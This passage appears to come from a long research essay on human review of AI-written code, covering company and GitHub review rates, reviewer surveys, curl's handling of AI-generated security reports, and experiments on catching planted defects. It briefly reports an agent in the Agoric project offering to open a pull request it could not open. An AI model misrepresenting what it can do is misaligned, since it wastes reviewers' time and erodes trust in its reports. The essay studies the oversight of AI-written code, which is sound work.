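The measures are rates, so if the revert rate stays flat while volume triples, the company has about three times as many reverts, and customers are affected by the total number of faults. The figures on bug fixes are ambiguous too. At April 2026 usage, developers were opening 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. AI may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs, or engineers may have been repairing new ones. The researchers could not tell which because they had no data from the company's issue tracker.

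A revert also requires somebody to notice the problem. In the earlier example of the export button that leaks customer records, the feature appears to work, so nobody has a reason to undo the change until a customer or an attacker finds the leak. That could easily take longer than 14 days. The repair may then come from a different engineer, and the follow-up measure only tracks the original author.

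Rare disasters would not show up in the revert rate either. Suppose one change in 5,000 causes a serious security failure, and weaker review doubles that rate. At 10,000 changes a month, serious failures would rise from two a month to four. Even if engineers reverted every one of those changes, the revert rate would rise by only 0.02 percentage points, too little to notice on a chart.

Gradual damage to the code is even harder to measure. A hundred changes can each be acceptable but together fill the code with duplicated logic that no one on the team understands. Nobody reverts them, because no single change is at fault. A year later, the engineers find that each repair takes longer than it used to. The study's data end ten months after the mandate, and much of the AI-written code arrived in the last few months of that period.

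The study also did not test whether the AI reviewers caught the defects human reviewers would have caught. If they did, the loss of human review may have let through few additional defects.

### Do other companies look like this?

The best comparison is a study of hundreds of firms by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton, who use data from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics about engineering teams. In the August 2026 version of their paper, adopting coding agents led firms to produce 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The number of completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out a gain above 12%.

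Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with data through August 2026. Chris Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), a newsletter essay on the revision, reports larger effects: 44% more lines, 35.7% more pull requests, and 13.7% more completed tasks, the last of borderline significance. That already exceeds the ceiling in the August version, so the estimates are still changing.

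The revision's findings on review are nearly the opposite of those from the company with the mandate. Time from submission to approval rose 56.1%, and comments per change rose 38.6%. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on writing code fell by 22.7%, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

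Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams rubber-stamp the work when output triples. He had based that claim on teams he had seen and on vendors' studies, and he withdrew it after reading the revision. He now thinks that review works as a safeguard under heavy load, and that the delay comes from people catching problems and sending the work back.

Both findings can be true, because the increases in volume are so different. In the Jellyfish data, review labour and lines of code rose by almost the same percentage, so review effort per line stayed about the same. A firm can do that by shifting some of its engineers' time from writing to reviewing. At the company with the mandate, pull requests rose by 210%, and it would have needed to at least triple its review effort to keep up. Perhaps firms increase review effort up to some point and then start approving changes with less review.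 Two studies aren't enough to locate that point, and a company's rules on automatic approval may matter as much as its volume.

Woodruff has two reservations about the Jellyfish results, and both seem right. Firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and a count of bug reports is very different from a count of outages. He also points out that people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. If reviewers need that familiarity, a firm can't quickly clear a backlog by hiring.

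AI reviewers may not relieve the backlog either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* surveyed developers and found that those who had adopted AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews. This is a correlation, and developers with the heaviest loads may have been the most eager to adopt AI review.

Vendors report larger changes. Faros AI, which sells developer analytics, found in 2025 that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). For 2026, *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites Faros data on 22,000 developers showing that median time in review rose 441.5% and pull requests merged without any review rose 31.3%. Faros compared each organization's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption, and much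 else may have changed between those periods. The 31.3% is also hard to interpret. If it refers to the number of unreviewed pull requests, and the total number merged rose by more than 31.3%, then the share merged without review fell.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that has a similar conflict of interest, since its sponsor sells AI code review. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 14% said their organizations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. These results point in the same direction as the academic work, but the exact numbers deserve less weight.

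### Steering and reviewing at the AI laboratories

The AI laboratories have gone furthest in using AI to write code, but they publish little about how closely people check it. Google says engineers approve its AI-generated code, but that could mean anything from approving it without comment to reading it carefully for an hour. At the company with the mandate, more than two thirds of changes still had some human review in 2026, but only about a fifth had a written comment.

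Google DeepMind's October 2026 figure, that roughly 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, measures steering, not review. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but that "humans remain involved", and that the process as a whole is not accelerating significantly.

When an engineer has corrected an agent several times, the resulting change is easier to review because at least one person knows what it is for. But this steering takes time that engineers could spend reviewing. If agents improve and the 88% falls, engineers will get some of that time back, but more of the changes that reach them will be ones nobody has thought about yet.

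Anthropic has described how the team behind its coding agent, Claude Code, works now that Claude writes roughly 90% of the team's code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the team keeps a complete mental picture of the codebase. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, presumably with AI doing most of the reviewing. That is far more scrutiny than any person would have given the change, and it may well have caught more bugs, but whoever arrived in the morning had to read all those rounds of discussion before they could explain why the code was written that way.

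## How much human review does AI-written code get in open-source projects?

Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone propose changes to it. Unlike a company, they can't tell the people who write the code to write less and review more when there is too much to review. A few maintainers, often volunteers, decide what to merge, while many outsiders send a single change and never review anything. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors but wrote less than 2% of the commits.

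The effort of writing a plausible patch used to limit how many people submitted. With a coding agent, a stranger can submit one in minutes, and the maintainer still has to read it. One reviewer in Rahman and colleagues' survey objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

A security report to curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, used to occupy three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each. Reviewing one report therefore took 1.5 to 12 hours of expert time, while a chatbot can write one in a minute.

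### Counting reviews on GitHub

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the reviews of 33,596 pull requests written by coding agents. The sample came from AIDev, a collection of more than 932,000 pull requests with labels for human and AI authorship, and was limited to repositories with at least 100 stars. Stars are bookmarks from GitHub users and a rough sign of popularity.

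About 61% of these pull requests had no recorded review. Of those that did, AI alone reviewed 59%, both people and AI reviewed 31%, and people alone reviewed 10%. People took part in recorded reviews of about 16% of all the agents' pull requests.

The study's second comparison suggests that maintainers do not ignore agents' work. It covers only repositories where the dataset has pull requests written by both agents and humans.

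| Same repositories | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| With any human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Of those reviewed: by AI only | 58% | 53% |
| Of those reviewed: by people and AI | 34% | 22% |
| Of those reviewed: by people only | 8% | 25% |

In these projects, agents' changes were reviewed slightly more often than human-written ones, and people took part in reviewing both about equally often. The two groups differed much more in how often people reviewed alone. Even for human-written changes, AI reviewers working alone did more than half of the recorded reviews.

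The table includes 9,616 of the original 33,596 agent-written pull requests. The other 23,980 came from projects with no human-written pull requests in the comparison, and about 74% of them had no recorded review, so the 61% figure mostly reflects these projects. Some of the projects probably belong to one person who directs an agent and merges the results, with no colleague to review them. AIDev also holds only a sample of human-written pull requests, so a quiet project could easily be left out of the comparison by chance while a busy one was included.

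The comparison within the same projects is better evidence of whether maintainers treat AI-written code differently. The 61% figure is more useful as a rough measure of how much agent-written code gets no visible check.

### What the record leaves out

Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed only if somebody left a comment. Their data therefore don't distinguish between a change that a maintainer read in full and approved without comment and one that nobody opened. The error could be large, since about half of all pull requests at the company with the AI mandate were approved without comment. A pull request counted as unreviewed may also never have been merged.

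Recorded human participation also overstates the amount of review, because some of it is not review. Duma and colleagues sorted the human comments by their wording and found that, in the shared repositories, 26% of those on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Even the comments they classed as human review include "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), because the people labelling the comments often disagreed about how to separate such remarks from evaluation.

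The study's counts work out to about 43 of these human-review comments per 100 agent-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones. People took part in both equally often but commented less on the agents' code itself. The study did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, which might explain part of the gap.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI, so many of the reviewers are probably employees. It counts a pull request as reviewed if a person other than the author gave it a formal review, which should include approvals without comments. The review rate was typically lower for AI-written pull requests than for others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

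That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, regardless of how many pull requests they had submitted. A small number of very prolific AI users, whose work gets little review, must therefore be lowering the average. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

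Both studies suggest that how much review code gets depends more on who submits it, and how much they submit, than on whether AI wrote it. It isn't clear why prolific contributors get less review. Colleagues may be unable to keep up with them, or may trust them and see less need to check.

### Slightly longer conversations

Human reviewers' discussions of AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than their discussions of human-written code, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 active GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation is a thread of comments on one block of changed lines.

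The widely cited 11.8% increase in rounds is smaller than it sounds, because a round here is a single comment. Threads on human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase brings the average to about 1.97, or roughly one extra comment in every five threads. The count includes the agent's own replies, so reviewers had to read some of the extra comments but didn't write them.

In one thread from the Agoric software project, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, but later admitted that it could not create pull requests. After 16 turns, the reviewer wished it would say so "before you offer to do something that you cannot do".

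Only 6,519 of the conversations, about 2%, involve a person reviewing AI-written code. Because the study covers only conversations, it also leaves out changes that people merged without discussion. Its result is similar to the company study's, where AI-written changes also drew slightly more human comments.

Reviewers' comments on AI-written and human-written code differed more in kind than in number. Questions about the purpose or design of the code made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human-written code, but 17% on AI-written code. Reviewers of AI-written code were also more likely to propose a change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness (33% against 12%). Perhaps they see little point in asking an agent for its reasons. If so, they may be approving code with less understanding of why it was written that way.

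### What reviewers say they do differently

Rahman and colleagues' survey adds the reviewers' own accounts. Its 239 respondents were in 31 countries, and about half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a second paper by the same team (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026), reports the same recruitment and number of respondents. The two papers almost certainly describe one survey, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

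The team found nearly 3,900 public email addresses through software repositories and advertised on LinkedIn. Most people it could have reached did not take part, and those who did may have stronger views than their colleagues.

Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem for 60.7% of respondents, with 25.9% calling them a major problem and 34.8% a minor one. A larger share, 78%, said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

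Respondents also ranked eight review activities by how much time each takes, once for human-written changes and once for AI-written changes. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 means the most time and 8 the least.

| Activity | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the purpose from the description | 2.98 | 4.01 |
| Reasoning about difficult logic | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Inspecting the surrounding code | 3.86 | 3.42 |
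| Checking tests of risky behaviour | 3.87 | 3.38 |
| Weighing design and maintainability | 4.75 | 5.30 |
| Writing feedback | 5.25 | 6.06 |
| Running the code | 5.98 | 4.91 |
| Coordinating with others | 6.12 | 5.74 |

With AI-written code, reviewers say they spend more of their time running the code and less reading the description or writing feedback. This makes sense if they distrust the description and don't expect the author to learn from the feedback. Reviewers ranked these activities against each other, so the results don't show whether the whole review takes longer.

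Reviewers also reported wanting different evidence before approving a change. For human-written code, the most common deciding factor was tests that cover the risky behaviour (41%). For AI-written code, it was the reviewer's own reasoning through the critical cases (55%, compared with 28.5% for human-written code). Only 24% said tests would decide their approval of AI-written code, even though more of them would run or inspect the tests. An agent that misunderstands a task can write a test based on the same misunderstanding, so the test passes even though the code is wrong.

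When part of a change was probably fine but respondents could not verify it in time, 44% would block the change if AI had written it, compared with 19% if a person had. About a third said one of the most useful things to receive with AI-written code was a signed statement that the submitter can explain and maintain the change, twice the share who said this for human-written code. A similar share wanted a summary of which parts the AI had generated and which a person had edited.

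People don't always review as strictly as they say they do. The survey's questions about human-written code always came first, which encourages respondents to describe a contrast. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on whether 385 developers accepted it. The GitHub records show fewer evaluative comments on agents' work, which seems inconsistent with the extra scrutiny respondents reported. But running code on one's own machine leaves no trace on GitHub, so both the survey answers and the records could be accurate.

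### Rules for rationing attention

Some projects have responded with formal rules. Rahman and colleagues summarize an analysis that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a person to be involved, and about half required contributors to disclose their use of AI. A later analysis of 281 policies found a similar pattern, and the most common countermeasure was to close unwanted pull requests aggressively.

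Disclosure is easy to require, but it doesn't save reviewers much work, because a maintainer who knows that an agent wrote the code still doesn't know whether anyone has checked it. When Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what rule they would add, some suggested limiting how many AI-written pull requests one contributor can have open at once. Others wanted contributors to discuss an idea before sending code, and one proposed "No unsolicited PRs, ever." A limit on open pull requests addresses the queueing problem directly, because it slows the arrival of new work when reviewers fall behind.

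The curl project has tried several kinds of rules, mostly for reports of security flaws, which take time from the same few experts who review pull requests. In May 2025 Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, announced that everyone reporting a flaw would have to say whether they had used AI. The team would instantly ban anyone who sent what it judged to be "AI slop", meaning worthless generated text. Stenberg said the project had not yet seen a valid security report made with AI's help.

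These rules did not reduce the load enough. In *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) announced on January 26, 2026 that curl would stop paying outsiders for finding vulnerabilities. The news feed LinuxBot quotes his complaint that the "never-ending slop submissions take a serious mental toll to manage". According to the project's new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the prospect of a reward had led people to invent flaws "in bad faith" and had overloaded the project.

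The project also moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub, but reversed the move within a month. *curl security moves again* (2026) calls the switch to GitHub a mistake and announces a return to HackerOne from March 1, still with no reward money.

By spring the reports had become much better. Stenberg credits this to the AI tools, which had been producing nonsense but now found real problems, rather than to the end of the bounty. When someone on a social network asked what curl had changed, he replied, under the name bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

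Better reports did not reduce the work. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (April 11, 2026), that reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate. In what he called a "totally unscientific poll", more than twenty other open-source projects told him that they too were getting more reports of decent quality. A team can dismiss a fabricated flaw once it has exposed it, but for a real one it has to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish a warning to users.

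Stenberg says that slop has practically disappeared since the spring, and that all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent. Asking people whether they used AI doesn't help sort reports if everyone gives the same answer. Banning AI would mean ignoring real flaws in software that billions of devices use, which he refuses to do.

The curl project has not brought back its bug bounty. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, and it keeps only more serious ones private on HackerOne. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below that more serious level. The team hopes outsiders will help assess and fix the public flaws, and accepts that attackers will have more time to study them before a fix ships.

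Soon afterwards, on November 5, Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email, through a free scanning service the project had volunteered for. According to Stenberg, the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The last report recommended a patch that would have introduced the flaw it was meant to fix, so someone who applied it without understanding the code could have made curl less safe. When Stenberg wrote about the batch, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed and he was considering whether to stay in the program.

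The curl project allows AI assistance with new code, and its maintainers use AI reviewers in addition to human ones. A person still decides whether to merge each change. This may be easier for curl than for many projects, because a few of its developers work on it full time.

### The cost to honest newcomers

Rules against careless submissions also affect careful contributors. Ending curl's bug bounty took money away from honest researchers too. In ordinary code review, newcomers are most at risk because they have no record of good work for maintainers to rely on.

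Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. Projects may be turning away good newcomers, or more newcomers may be sending bad code that projects are right to reject. The merge rate alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The surveyed reviewers were more lenient than many of the formal policies. Only 12.6% would close a newcomer's pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output. Most (56%) would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change, and 38% would ask them to discuss the problem before sending code. Some respondents may have overstated their patience, which is also harder to maintain with many real newcomers than with one hypothetical newcomer.

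Newcomers can do most of what persuades these reviewers. More than 80% said that responding professionally to feedback, or giving real evidence of testing, would strongly influence them, while only 23% said the same of an active GitHub profile. But newcomers can respond well to feedback only if someone gives it, so maintainers who automatically close suspicious pull requests never find out which submitters would have responded.

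Review is one of the main ways newcomers learn a project's code and customs, and some of them later become maintainers who can share the reviewing. Giving newcomers less explanation could therefore leave projects with fewer reviewers in the long run. Several respondents used to explain their reasoning but now send a short checklist when a submission looks generated. A beginner whose writing looks like AI output would get the same checklist. One reviewer who has stopped writing long explanations still helps "genuine newcomers", but first asks them to show that they understand the change.

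## Do reviewers catch the defects in AI-written code?

Records of comments and approvals show how much attention reviewers give AI-written code, but not whether they find the defects. Few experiments have planted defects in code that participants believed an AI had written and counted how many they caught. In the most direct of these, programmers fixed 28 of 71 planted defects (39%).

### An agent that was sometimes wrong

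In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. For each task, the participant asked a coding agent to write one function, which the agent put straight into the file. Participants could read or edit the code, run it on their own inputs, or question the agent. The function had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit it. Participants could not see what was in these checks, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

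The researchers controlled what the agent produced in each of the six tasks. Its code was correct in two, had an obvious fault in two, and had a silent defect in two. The obvious faults made the checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. With the silent defects, the checks passed. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their solutions had fared, and then did another three. One silent-defect result was lost, leaving 71.

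| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 |
| Build class attendance lists | Drops people who attend a second class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different after sorting | 6 of 12 |
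| Total each member's bill | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

The 39% average covers rates from 8% to 75%, so it depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. It would be a mistake to treat it as a constant of human reviewing in the formula for escaped defects.

The finding about confidence is more general because it held across all six tasks. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one (averaging 4.12 and 4.30 in the first round, for example), so their confidence was almost no help in judging which functions were safe to merge.

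Time spent was a better guide to whether participants fixed the silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone to repairing the defect and testing again, but the functions were so short that repairs are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Of the 36 participants, 6 described themselves as beginner Python programmers, 23 as intermediate and 7 as advanced. The beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, the intermediates 39% and the advanced programmers 57%. Experienced professionals might therefore do better than the average participant, although the beginner and advanced groups were very small. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

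The experiment also differs from ordinary code review in ways that could push the result in either direction. Participants were checking work they had requested, so they knew its purpose, and their mistakes had no consequences. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth more effort. But two thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, which should have made participants more suspicious than they would be of an agent that is nearly always right.

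### Why the refund error passed

The billing task shows how a defect can get past both the automatic checks and a fairly sensible person. The function has to calculate what each member owes from a list of charges. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't count. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations, so it ignored them instead of subtracting them.

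The amounts below are invented, but the behaviour is that of the planted defect.

| Charges for one member | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved 50, approved 30 | 80 | 80 |
| Approved 50, cancelled 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved 50, refunded 50 | 0 | 50 |

Automatic checks made up of cases like the first three would all pass. Rerunning the code on the supplied example would not reveal the error, and neither would asking the agent in general terms to check its work, unless it happened to think of refunds. Even a participant who tested a cancellation, which is a reasonable concern, would have seen the right answer. Testing an approved charge with an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance has to be zero. A careful reader could also find the error without running the code.

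This was the easiest of the six defects. To find it, participants just had to try each of the three kinds of charge named in the brief. Only one participant in twelve fixed the defect caused by a single wrong character. The code compared two times with "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it merged a class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 in the same room into one long class. To catch this, a participant had to think of back-to-back classes.

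Dissanayake and colleagues identified where checking stopped in each of the 71 cases. In 6, the participant relied on the compulsory checks alone. In 23, they added a generic check, such as rerunning the example. In 5, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another 5, they produced output that showed the error but did not recognize it, and in 4 they recognized the error but failed to repair it. The remaining 28 cases were successes.

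In two thirds of the failures, nobody tested anything specific to the task, although more than nine in ten cases involved some checking beyond the minimum. Most of these participants would have seemed diligent if review were measured by activity (commands run, questions asked, files opened). One participant explained, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted, and they were more likely to understand what the output meant. Practice may explain part of this. Feedback may also have helped, but reviewers at work seldom get it, and may hear about a missed defect months later or never.

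### Does one visible failure make people more careful?

Several participants said that catching an obvious error by the agent had made them suspicious of its later work, but overall this did not improve their results. They fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it.

The timing may have mattered, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. It looks as if a failure puts people on guard and a single success is enough to reassure them. If so, people reviewing a good agent will rarely be on guard when a defect arrives, because nearly every defect will follow a run of successes.

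But the sample is very small. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed between positions, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Their main test gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. One more fix among the 11 cases would have raised the p-value of a simple comparison between the groups to about 0.14. The paper's totals leave one fix unaccounted for, since 40% of 35 cases is 14 fixes but the group counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13. The researchers call the result suggestive, and it shouldn't carry more weight than that until someone repeats the study with more people.

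### Professionals judging AI-written assertions

A larger experiment found the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a given condition is false. For the billing function, an assertion might check that the total equals approved charges minus refunds. Some researchers hope that people could review short assertions instead of the full code, but this would only work if people can tell good assertions from bad ones.

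Each participant saw ten functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and decided whether the assertion described the function correctly. They correctly identified 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

The participants did somewhat better than guessing, since they rejected 49% of the wrong assertions but only 26% of the right ones. They still leaned towards accepting. A reviewer with that habit will look competent as long as most of the work is correct, because the weakness shows only when the work has defects.

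The worst case involved a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. When the assertion about it was correct, 92% of participants said so, but only 10% noticed when it was wrong. The wrong assertion looked reasonable, but it failed whenever a shared element appeared more than once in the first list. As with the back-to-back classes, participants had to think of an input they hadn't been shown.

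Participants who spotted a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, against 97 seconds for those who accepted it. This supports the timing result from *Looks Fine to Me*, and these times are easier to interpret because they don't include any repair work. The difference doesn't prove that more time would help, because someone who senses a problem will naturally spend longer confirming it.

Comments in plain English did not improve people's judgement overall either, though the researchers had predicted they would. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required were worse than accurate ones. Accuracy was 54% with these incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, though that gap could be chance. People's confidence went up. The description that comes with an agent's change may be incomplete in the same way.

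Unlike the smaller study, this one found no sign that experience improved accuracy. The two studies used quite different tasks, and the assertions here came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but it is unknown whether people find the remaining ones easier or harder to spot.

### What an "AI-generated" label changes

Participants in both experiments knew that an AI had written the material. They might have missed just as much if they had believed a colleague wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) showed reviewers the same code with and without a label, to separate the effect of the label from that of the code.

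Their 32 participants worked at 20 software organizations and had seven years' experience on average. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People wrote all the code, which came from versions of two open-source projects that predate October 2021. The researchers labeled some passages as the output of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI, with a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The same passage was labeled for some participants and not for others.

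The eye tracker measured fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause of more than 200 milliseconds on one spot, and the total length of the fixations indicates how long someone spent processing a passage. A saccade is the jump between two fixations. Short jumps suggest close reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

Reviewers spent longer on passages labelled as AI-written, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped hardly changed, so they don't seem to have read more closely. Of the 32 participants, 20 said they had applied the same criteria to both kinds of code. The other 12 said their criteria had shifted, for instance towards logical correctness.

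The experiment doesn't show that reviewers find more defects in code they believe to be AI-written, only that they look at it longer. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the reviews realistic, but they did not score who found them, and they told participants so. The label also came with a highlighted box and a prompt, and 14 participants used the prompt during their review. Some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, which is useful work but would not happen with a label alone.

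Experiments that did measure outcomes give mixed results. Rahman and colleagues summarize three of them. In the one with 385 developers, the AI label had no clear effect on decisions, but people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In a study of 28 students, those who knew that the code came from an AI put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. In a study of 37 students, participants accepted changes slightly less often when the stated author was a machine, although those changes came from an older repair tool rather than a current agent.

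A label unrelated to AI can also change how reviewers direct their attention without a detectable change in their accuracy. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) told 37 students that a patch came from either a senior or a junior developer. The students distributed their gaze differently depending on the label, but their performance did not differ significantly.

The label therefore probably isn't the main problem. The difficulty of the code and the kind of defect seem to matter more.

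### How well do people review human-written code?

Detection rates as low as 39% predate coding agents. In *Less is More* (2022), roughly 150 participants reviewed code containing two planted vulnerabilities. Of these, 37% found one, 53% found the other, and about four in ten found neither.

Participants told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability (the figure comes from a statistical model and probably refers to odds). Some of those who still missed one said they had overlooked it, and others said they lacked the knowledge.

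*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) separated these two explanations by warning participants after their first review that the code contained a vulnerability, then letting them look again. For one flaw, 46% of those who had missed it then found it. These reviewers had the necessary knowledge but had not been looking for that kind of problem. Most participants could recognize SQL injection, a well-known attack in which hostile input becomes a database command. Many could not find a second flaw in the handling of input even after the warning, so taking more care would not have helped them.

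Reviewers also often miss bugs in real projects. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites a study in which 54% to 56% of code reviews missed bugs. This is the share of reviews that missed at least one bug, not the share of bugs missed, so it can't be converted into a detection rate. The paper also cites a finding that unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. This suggests that review helps despite the missed bugs, though the link may only be a correlation.

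The 37%, the 39% and the 53% can't be compared directly because they come from different defects, participants and instructions, and Dissanayake's tasks show how much the choice of defect matters. Fagan's inspectors at Aetna found 82% of the errors that were eventually discovered, but they had a team, a procedure and many hours. A fair test would put the same defects in AI-written and human-written code and count how many defects reviewers found in each. The experiment with 385 developers came close, but it varied only the stated author of the code.

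The AI errors that are hardest to spot may resemble human ones. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026), a review of 126 studies, describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use AI models. Respondents found most bugs in AI-written code easy to identify, but had difficulty with misunderstandings of the task, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases, which are also typical of human programmers. The ignored refund and the back-to-back classes are errors of this kind.

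### Defects that stay in real projects

When researchers plant defects in code, they know what reviewers should find, but the tasks are artificial. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) instead studied real projects, collecting 302,579 commits with explicit signs of AI authorship from 6,299 GitHub repositories. They ran static analysis on each commit, using programs that search code for suspicious patterns without running it. By comparing the files before and after the commit, they could attribute new problems to the lines the AI tool had changed.

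The study found 484,366 issues, in about 9% of the commits. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables or overly broad error handling, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Another 6.0% were correctness issues and 4.7% were security issues. All 28,931 correctness issues came from 1,650 commits, or about one commit in 180.

Some of the correctness issues are obvious. In Firecrawl, a project with more than 98,000 stars, the coding agent Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. An ordinary static checker flags this mistake at once, but the maintainers took 42 days to fix it.

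Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they could track were still present in the projects' latest versions. The share was almost the same, 22.8%, among issues more than nine months old. AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

The 22.7% does not measure the share of defects that reviewers missed, because the study did not examine whether anyone had reviewed the commits. As the GitHub counts showed, many agent-written changes get no recorded review. Issues that a reviewer noticed and decided to tolerate also count as surviving, while issues that disappeared because someone deleted the whole file count as resolved. The detection is also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about 86% were real.

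More importantly, static analysis can't detect most of the defects that are hardest for people to catch. The billing function would probably pass, because it is well-formed code that does something coherent, even though that isn't what the brief specified. Counts like these measure the problems that a machine can find easily, so we may learn very little from them about the ones that need human reviewers.

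The study also has no baseline of human-written code, so its figures can't show whether AI-written code is worse. The researchers left the baseline out deliberately because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so nobody can be sure which commits are purely human.

### More defects or weaker detection?

Two studies compare defects in human-written and AI-generated code, and neither finds one clearly better. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that code from three AI models was generally simpler and more repetitive and had more high-risk security vulnerabilities, while human code had more maintainability problems. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), static analysis flagged 429,247 defects in human-written Python, more than in the code from two AI models but fewer than the 574,916 in code from a third, Qwen. Both studies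 cover the same three model families, so they may share data and shouldn't count as fully independent.

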